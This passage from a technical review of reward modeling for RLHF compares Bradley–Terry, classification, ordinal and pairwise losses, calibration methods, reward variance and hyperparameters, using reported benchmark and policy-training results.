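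Some developers apply Platt scaling to single scores to estimate the probability that a response is good. This is harder than calibrating preference probabilities because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that one fitted curve can't cover both coding and creative writing, and that the curve becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning changes the responses. *InfAlign* (2024) defines calibration differently, requiring a score to match the response's rank among 100 samples from the policy. It found a similar problem, with the mismatch varying considerably among the ten prompts tested.

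### Changing the training instead

Soft targets can improve calibration if they reflect real disagreement. Label smoothing doesn't reflect disagreement, since it sets the same target for every pair. Vote shares are better in principle, but *Diverging Preferences* found limited benefits from training on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models gave to the response they favored.

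| Dataset | Training labels | Annotators agreed on a winner | Annotators agreed on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref | All annotators | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2 | All annotators | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Using all the labels made the models less confident about both ties and clear preferences. The gap between the two columns shrank from 0.13 to 0.09 on MultiPref and grew from 0.08 to 0.09 on HelpSteer2. Most of the change therefore resembles the effect of a higher temperature rather than better identification of close pairs.

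This matters because annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response, and its spread can represent differences among users. These models were better than standard reward models at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

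*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also replaces the single score with a distribution, here over a fixed set of ratings. Two versions of its model had ECEs of 0.106 and 0.052 on RewardBench, compared with the baseline's 0.267. The improvement is large, but fitting a single temperature to the baseline might also remove much of its error.

Early stopping also limits overconfidence, but the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss may not be the most accurate. A developer can instead choose the checkpoint by accuracy and then correct the scale of its rewards with temperature scaling, which takes little compute and requires no new training run.

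### Which uses need calibrated scores?

Best-of-n sampling with a single reward model doesn't need calibration, because correcting the scale of the scores doesn't change their order. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, scores that are too spread out have the same effect as a smaller penalty strength β, so uniform overconfidence does no harm if the developer tunes β anyway. Uneven overconfidence is harder to fix. If the scores are three times too spread out on medical questions and correct elsewhere, the penalty is effectively three times too weak on medical questions, and no single β suits both kinds of question. Whether better calibration leads to better policies is still an open question. Thies and colleagues leave the question to future work, and *RewardUQ* excludes reinforcement learning from its tests.

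Calibration matters most directly when a developer filters data by a fixed probability. If the developer keeps every pair whose favored response has at least a 75% chance of winning, using Model A would leave only the 50 clear pairs, with 90% of the model's choices correct. Using Model B would leave all 100, with 75% correct. Keeping the half of the pairs with the largest score differences avoids the problem, because temperature doesn't change how the pairs rank. When Peng and colleagues kept roughly the half of RM-Bench's normal pairs with the largest differences, accuracy was 87%, compared with 77% to 78% on all pairs.

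The same distinction applies to abstention, where a model passes uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. Low confidence has to identify the likely mistakes. A developer with some labeled data can then choose the confidence cutoff. *CAMEL* (2026) uses confidence to decide when a reward model should reflect further before making its final judgment. Across six base models, accuracy rose steadily with confidence on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, which makes such a cutoff useful even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

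However, calibration can't make up for an inaccurate judge. Nandakishore used the recalibrated judge as a first stage that sent its less confident cases to a 32-billion-parameter language model. To keep 97% of the larger model's accuracy, the system had to send it 92% to 100% of cases. Sending the same number of randomly chosen cases worked about as well.

Even a calibrated probability doesn't show whether new labels would help the model. A prediction of 50% could mean that people are evenly split or that the model has seen too little similar data to tell, and more labels would help only in the second case. The methods in *RewardUQ* try to distinguish the two cases by adding upper and lower bounds to each score, for example from the spread of an ensemble. The bounds passed the paper's calibration test with errors mostly below 0.04, but that test penalizes only bounds that are too narrow,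 so a model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect result.

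## Do reward models need the Bradley–Terry loss at all?

The Bradley–Terry loss aims for calibrated probabilities as well as the right order, although best-of-n sampling needs only the order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that an ordinary classification loss would therefore do. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers use a reward model to find the best responses. Any score that always rises with the true reward picks the same ones, so only the order matters.
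2. Annotators tend to pick the better response, and do so more reliably when the gap in true reward is larger. Their chance of being right is ξ(gap), where ξ can be any increasing function between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are two examples.
3. A model that agrees with such annotators' labels also agrees with the true order.

If these premises hold, the Bradley–Terry loss is one way to learn the order, but not the only one.

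The paper's name for the target is order consistency, the probability that the model orders a random pair the same way as the annotator. This is held-out accuracy on an unlimited supply of pairs. A theorem then connects it to the true order. Choose two small numbers, δ and ε, with ε below 0.15, and assume that

- the model agrees with the labels on at least 1 − δε of pairs
- on all but a share κ of pairs, annotators are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε

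The model then has the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs.

These conditions are demanding. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must match 99.5% of labels and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time on most pairs, yet the theorem guarantees at most 70% accuracy. If annotators make random errors on 5% of pairs, the model can match only 95% of labels, because it can't predict those errors. At that error rate, no choice of δ and ε guarantees more than about 11% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

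The third premise is still reasonable, for a simpler reason. If annotators are right more often than wrong on every pair, the most likely label is always the correct one, so a model that always predicts that label ranks the responses correctly. The second premise is weaker because it fails whenever most annotators prefer a polished wrong answer.

### Labeling each response separately

The proposed classifier ignores the pairing. It treats every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected response as a negative one:

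loss = −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected))

The classifier's output before the logistic function serves as the reward. The classification loss pushes this score above zero for chosen responses and below zero for rejected ones, which is stricter than ranking them in the right order. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13, but the rejected response alone adds 1.31 to the classification loss.

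The classifier's score estimates the log-odds that a response wins against its usual opponents. This gives the scores a natural zero point but can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is 2 points better than C. In 90% of its comparisons, A faces a response 2 points better than itself, while in 90% of C's comparisons, C faces one 2 points worse than itself. The remaining 10% are between A and C. A wins 20% of its comparisons and C wins 80%, so the classifier scores C higher. A model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would score A higher, because the loss accounts for the strength of the opponents. Drawing pairs at random largely avoids the problem.

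The researchers compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. Gold reward models labeled the pairs, choosing the better response with probability σ(a × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores. Raising a from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The reward models were small networks that took fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B as input, though some of the classifiers used decision trees instead. The researchers judged each reward model by the gold score of the response it ranked highest out of 500.

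The classifiers generally did better than models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and their scores fell less as the labels got noisier. With a = 1, they scored higher at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the classifiers can't have done better by describing annotators more accurately. They may have overfitted less. But the researchers used one untuned configuration for both losses and didn't fine-tune the underlying language model, which developers normally do.

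### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither loss requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. The paper proves that comparing responses across prompts makes labels more accurate on average, if rewards for every prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and ξ rises ever more slowly. Using different prompts tends to widen the reward gap between responses, and larger gaps are easier to judge. For example, an annotator with a = 1 labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly when rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% when the standard deviation is 2.

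In the experiments, cross-prompt pairs improved best-of-500 selection. They helped most when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and made little difference when the two were the best and worst of ten.

One weakness of this evidence is that some of the cross-prompt labels may reflect arbitrary per-prompt offsets rather than quality. The labels came from the gold models, and training a reward model on same-prompt pairs does not fix its offset for each prompt. The same gold models then did the scoring. It is also unclear whether people can judge if a poem is better than a solution to an unrelated math problem.

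### Order is not enough for reinforcement learning

Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy also depends on their size. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 0, 1 and 2, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The best policy gives the top response 67% of the time. Cubing the scores keeps their order but raises this to 99.9%.

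The paper claims only that order is enough in settings such as sampling-based optimization. The objection also doesn't prove Bradley–Terry scores have the right sizes. Fu and colleagues got better policies by passing those scores through a sigmoid, which changes their sizes but keeps their order.

### Skywork's comparison of eight losses

*Skywork-Reward* tested seven alternatives by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on its curated preference pairs. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

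| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ log σ(Δ) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(Δ) − 0.5, 0))^γ log σ(Δ) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
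| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(Δ)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

These losses differ mainly in which pairs they emphasize. The next table shows how strongly some of them push Δ upward, with illustrative settings of γ = 2, m = 2 and t = −1.

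| Score difference Δ | Plain | Focal | Hinge | Squared error | Tempered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1 | 10 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0 | −2 | 0.04 |

Focal loss gives very little weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, while the tempered log does the same for pairs that the model confidently misorders. At t = 0, the tempered log would be the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues used against noisy labels. The squared error pulls the two scores back together once the gap between them, Δ, exceeds the target m.

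The plain loss has the highest average, but several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The temperature loss is equivalent to the plain loss with rescaled rewards, because the reward head can cancel T by multiplying its weights. The two can differ only through details of training such as the starting scale, yet the temperature loss scored 1.5 points lower on Chat and 0.7 higher on Safety. Chat has only 358 pairs, so 1.5 points is about five pairs. The training data also overlapped with RewardBench. Removing the roughly 5,000 affected prompts and retraining raised the plain model's average from 93.8 to 94.3, a gain larger than its lead over the temperature loss or either focal loss.

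Cross-entropy did much worse than the other losses, mostly because of its low Chat score, even though it had done best in the embedding experiments. The results are compatible, since Bradley–Terry also did better in those experiments when the labels were clean, and Skywork had filtered its data heavily. Cross-entropy did have the best Safety score, possibly because complying with a dangerous request is bad whatever the alternative, whereas a decent chat answer can be chosen or rejected depending on the answer it is paired with.

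### Training on ratings as well as comparisons

Reward models can also be trained by regression on ratings, which came within a point of the best pairwise loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Ratings fix the zero point and scale of the scores, and a rating model can have a separate output for each attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a shared network with a preference head and a rating head. The loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error of the predicted ratings. The preference and rating datasets don't need to contain the same responses.

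With Gemma 2B and 400,000 preference pairs, the jointly trained preference head scored 72.8 on RewardBench, compared with 68.2 for plain Bradley–Terry and 71.5 for the best version of GRM. The rating head gained more; with Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, its score rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

However, the joint model was trained on ratings that were not used to train the plain model. In the 400,000-pair setting, these ratings covered another 240,000 responses. The gain therefore shows that ratings are useful extra data, but does not show that the joint loss makes better use of the same data.

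A better control is the baseline in which Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and a rating model separately and combined their scores. In best-of-n sampling, a gold model scored the combination lower than the preference model alone, because the rating model was weak. The joint model did better than both, and its gold score kept rising under PPO too. Sharing the network therefore seems to help beyond the effect of the extra labels.

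The theory behind the method is less convincing. In one theorem, the average rating r_m is at least c × r_s − ε, where r_s is the preference score and c and ε are some constants. But the theorem assumes bounded hidden states, which bounds both scores, so a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality. In another theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads, but this assumes that a single network is ideal for both tasks, in which case more labels of either kind would naturally help.

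### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* needs only preference pairs, but gives each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The model reads a prompt that asks for a rating, and the language-model head's probabilities for the nine digits form the distribution. If s_c and s_r are independent ratings drawn for the chosen and rejected responses,

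loss = −log P(s_c > s_r)

Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so the chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. After training, each response's score is its average rating, which here is 6.2 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one.

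The continuous version of this idea reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when each rating is a fixed score plus independent Gumbel noise of standard width. The nine-point version that the researchers trained does not contain the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Its scores must lie between 1 and 9, and its loss can reach zero at finite scores, for example when the chosen response is certain to get a 6 and the rejected one a 5. It also counts equal ratings as a failure, so two identical responses with evenly spread ratings each have only a 44% chance of beating the other.

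With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1% across all the benchmarks. In a separate role-playing test, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models and averaged four measures of accuracy.

| Loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
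| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal loss beat the plain loss both times, but adding a margin to the plain loss closed nearly all the gap. The last row uses extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training steers each response's rating toward the matching third of the scale. Those labels were less useful on general benchmarks, where most of them came from an AI annotator. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they lowered the overall average from 74.2 to 73.9.

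### When no single score fits the data

All the losses so far train a model to give each response a single score, which may not be able to describe people's preferences. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that averaged preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

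The best Bradley–Terry fit in such cases is still the set of scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes this as a pull toward the best transitive approximation. For the three groups, the fit gives every response the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair.

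Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that scores can fit the preferences perfectly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. For example, if each step in the loop from A to B to C and back to A has log-odds of log 2, the total is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08, so no scores fit perfectly.

Xing also shows how inattentive annotators can cause the same problem. In this model,

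log-odds of preferring A to B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

The default covers habits such as favoring a familiar format. The attention factor is low when the difference between two responses is hard to notice, so a near-even vote can mean that they are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few people spotted. If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, the fitted scores can rank responses in the wrong order, as in Xing's example, where the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

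| Comparison | Log-odds | Share preferring the better response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority prefers the better response in every pair. Yet if all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so it wrongly ranks B first. When pairs are equally common, the fit always ranks responses by their overall win rates, which are 60% for A and 64% for B. The classification loss would also rank B first.

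The order also depends on which pairs the developer collects. In Xing's approximation for small log-odds, A ranks first again if the B–C pair is less than a third as common as each of the other pairs. More labels from the same annotators don't solve this, because preference labels alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Even with no default and a known level of attention, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two similar responses is better.

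Xing tested the single-score assumption on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). This rules out a perfect fit, but the misfit is only about 0.001 bits per vote after a correction for noise. The excess was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes compare whole language models across many prompts, so they don't show how common loops are among responses to a single prompt.

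A single score per response can fit pairwise labels perfectly without revealing that groups of annotators disagree. If half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels can't in general identify such groups, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

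### Models that compare responses directly

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which one wins. It can represent cycles, and it would choose A in Xing's example because A beats both of the others. But it needs more computation, since comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 passes through the model, while scoring each response separately takes 16. A cycle may also leave no clear winner. Nash learning from human feedback handles this by searching for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-group cycle, that policy gives each response one-third of the time.

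The ordinal model can also represent cyclic preferences, even though it rates each response separately. Suppose A is equally likely to get a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B a rating of 1, 6 or 8, and C a rating of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three average 5, so the cycle disappears when each response's ratings are reduced to their average.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for two 27-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained as baselines, one pairwise and one Bradley–Terry. The pairwise model scored higher on RewardBench (87.1 to 81.7), but the Bradley–Terry model had the higher average on the other three benchmarks (64.3 to 62.9).

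### Does any alternative win repeatedly?

No alternative has consistently outperformed the plain Bradley–Terry loss in tests with the same data and base model. Classification did better on fixed embeddings with noisy labels, but scored 6 points lower when Skywork fine-tuned a whole network on cleaner data. Regression did about as well as the pairwise losses, and none of Skywork's variants improved the average score. The ordinal loss has the best record, with small gains at two model sizes, but both results come from the team that developed it.

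Tuning is the least controlled part of these comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tried several learning rates for each pairwise loss, whereas the embedding experiments deliberately used one configuration throughout. The losses produce gradients of very different sizes, so a setting that suits one may work poorly for another, and tuning each loss separately could erase gaps of one or two points.

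## Do loss and hyperparameter choices lead to better language models?

Most comparisons of reward-model losses report only held-out accuracy. Gains in accuracy translate fairly well into better responses with best-of-n selection, where the policy stays fixed, but much less reliably with reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps moving toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO

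Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and the researchers graded the response that each reward model ranked first. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Stronger policies made a poor test because more of their responses were correct, so the choice among them mattered less.

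The researchers also ran PPO with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
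| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

For the nine models in the first row, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.72 with best-of-16 results and at −0.26 with PPO results. Without the weakest model, the best-of-16 correlation falls to 0.35. The benchmark therefore separates bad reward models from good ones but gives little information about how the good ones rank. Reward models trained with two versions of a loss usually differ by less than these nine do.

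The Llama-based reward models scored the starting policy's responses most accurately, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which may be part of the reason, but they didn't test this. Changing a reward model's base model could raise its benchmark score by 4 points and lower the PPO result by 5, a larger effect than most changes of loss have had.

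### What a point of accuracy is worth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers optimized a Llama 3 8B policy against the substitute and measured

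share of gain = (gold score after optimizing the substitute − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − starting gold score)

The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different gains. Flipping labels also creates larger differences in quality than a new loss does. When the reward models differed only in the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well, possibly because the models were so similar.

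The most useful test pairs for predicting best-of-n results compared middling responses with poor ones, while the most useful pairs for PPO compared the best responses with middling ones. Calibration error barely predicted either method's results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the policy's performance better than its average does.

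A simple model from the same paper helps put a value on small gains. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true ones, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

and best-of-n achieves a share ρ of the gain that a perfect reward model would give. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to ρ = 0.71, and 76% to ρ = 0.73. The extra point is therefore worth about 3% more true improvement. With n = 16, the selected response would be 1.29 standard deviations better than average instead of 1.25.

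Independent noise of this kind can't make the true score fall as selection gets stronger. But Wen and colleagues found that it fell for nearly every substitute under one of their gold models and hardly at all under another, though accuracy was similar in both cases. So some errors are systematic, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal them.

### Moderately accurate teachers

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* found that moderately accurate reward models led to the best policies. The paper used reward models saved at many points in training, with accuracies between 44% and 77%. Separate judge models scored the policies' answers for relevance, factuality and completeness.

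The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The judges' accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, less than a point above those of the best reward models they were checking, so they may not have been able to recognize when a slightly better reward model had improved a policy. The reward models' accuracy also changed with training time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The variability of a reward model's scores might also matter. Compared with the most accurate reward models in the paper, those that led to the best policies gave more variable scores on relevance and completeness but less variable scores on factuality.

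### Score variance as a teaching signal

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO and RLOO update the policy based on how far each response's score is from the average. If all the responses the policy is likely to generate score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

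The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which for one prompt is

V = average of (r(y) − r̄)² over responses y from the policy

where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. V is also half the average squared score difference between two responses drawn from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), with V averaged over the training prompts. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since it might grow quickly. They show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which rules that out.

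An example with two reward models shows the tradeoff. Suppose the policy has two possible responses to every prompt, one truly better than the other, and writes each half the time.

- Model 1 scores the better response higher on every prompt, but only by 0.1.
- Model 2 scores the better response higher on 80% of prompts and the worse one higher on the other 20%, always by 1 point.

Model 1 has 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.0025. Model 2 has 80% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.25. If the policy learns each prompt separately by following the exact gradient, with no KL penalty, the probability p of the response that the reward model favors grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)² × (score gap). Training with Model 1 therefore takes ten times as long as training with Model 2 to reach the same p. The table shows how often the policy gives the truly better response.

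| Training time | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 57% |
| 10 | 62% | 76% |
| 100 | 94% | 80% |

Model 2 improves the policy more in a short run, but training with it can never raise the policy above 80%. Developers often train for only a few epochs to avoid overoptimization, so the reward model that improves the policy faster may be the better choice in practice.

Multiplying Model 1's scores by ten would remove its disadvantage, but standardizing them over a general dataset might not. If that dataset includes broken text that Model 1 scores 5 points lower, the standard deviation mostly reflects the gap between broken text and the rest, which the policy never needs to learn. GRPO standardizes scores within each prompt, so in this example it would learn equally fast from both models' gaps, but it can also amplify noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of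 Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common image reward models give nearly identical scores to all the images for one prompt. Dividing by such a small spread trains the policy on meaningless differences, and image quality declines as the score rises.

### Testing the variance theory

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models with labels from a gold model, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. They put all the scores on one scale and used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows four of these reward models and the gold model.

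| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one epoch, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. The gold score rose slowly under the compressed model, despite that model's perfect accuracy. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved the gold score faster than the gold model did. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the imperfect models.

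These correlations come from only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but slow, which helps explain the negative figures for accuracy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most but didn't produce the highest gold score. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

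*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, proves that under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards. This improvement is in the training reward, so it can still be overoptimization.

### Which losses change the variance?

Large margins and long training on single labels tend to increase the scale of all the scores, while label smoothing and penalties on squared scores reduce it. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², but standardizing the scores cancels this, as does adjusting the KL penalty and learning rate to match.

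Other choices change the score gaps between the policy's own responses relative to the gaps elsewhere, which rescaling can't undo. Giving ties a target of 50% pulls the scores of similar responses together. This lowers the variance, which is appropriate if the responses are equally good. NormBT strengthens the updates from pairs with similar hidden states, so it should help separate responses from a single policy. Applying a sigmoid to the scores shrinks the differences among very good responses, which slows learning as the policy improves. Centering each prompt's scores has no effect.

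These are predictions from the formulas, and studies of the losses rarely report reward variance for a fixed policy. The clearest measured effect comes from the choice of training data. In the table above, taking all the training pairs from the policy doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, with the same loss function.

### Validation loss and the random seed

Two reward models can lead to different policies even with the same loss, dataset and listed settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in the random seed, which set the reward head's starting weights and the data order. Their validation losses were nearly equal when the labels had no added noise.

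The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model judged the picks. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This shows that validation loss is an unsafe way to choose between seeds, though five models are too few to show that it is useless in general. Picking the best of so many responses depends on the few with extreme scores, and an ordinary validation set contains hardly any of those.

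Combining the reward models from the five seeds worked better than using a single one. It raised final best-of-n performance by about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models prevented it.

### Learning rate, batch size and initialization

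Published recipes vary widely. One of the more unusual is in *OR Else* (2026), a policy-optimization paper whose reward model has a frozen 1-billion-parameter network and a trainable two-layer head.

| Recipe | Trained part | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OR Else* | Head only, 1 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 |
| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Whole model, up to 1.3 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
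| Wen and colleagues | Whole model, 8 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Whole model, 70 billion | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 128 |

Larger models generally get lower learning rates. A new head can use a much higher one when the network is frozen, because the updates can't damage pretrained features. But freezing also limits how well the model can fit the data. The *OR Else* reward model used dropout of 0.1 and trained for three epochs on 8,000 pairs, yet it ordered only 60% to 61% of pairs correctly, even on its training data.

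Batch sizes reported in papers can be misleading. The ensemble recipe lists a batch size of 32, but each epoch of training covered 46,000 pairs in 359 steps, or about 128 pairs per step. The 32 is probably the batch size on each of several processors.

Wen and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training. This warm-up should limit the damage from the first updates, when the head's weights are still close to random. But experiments that vary only the warm-up or only the head's starting weights are hard to find. The ensemble experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights either, because changing the seed also changes the data order. The best evidence on batch size is still Skywork's switch to much larger batches, which left final performance unchanged but was not a clean test.

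The learning rate has a clearer effect. This table compares it with other choices, using Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results for reward models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Scores | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, one epoch | 55.6 to 60.0 | 4.4 |
| Training data | Tulu 3 8B SFT, best settings | 63.5 to 68.2 | 4.7 |
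| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B family, both datasets, best settings | 64.9 to 72.8 | 7.9 |
| No listed setting | Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 59.1 to 60.0 | 0.9 |
| No listed setting | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 71.9 to 72.9 | 1.0 |

By comparison, the weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* beat the plain loss by about one point on the first RewardBench. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a poorly chosen learning rate can easily lose more points than a better loss gains.

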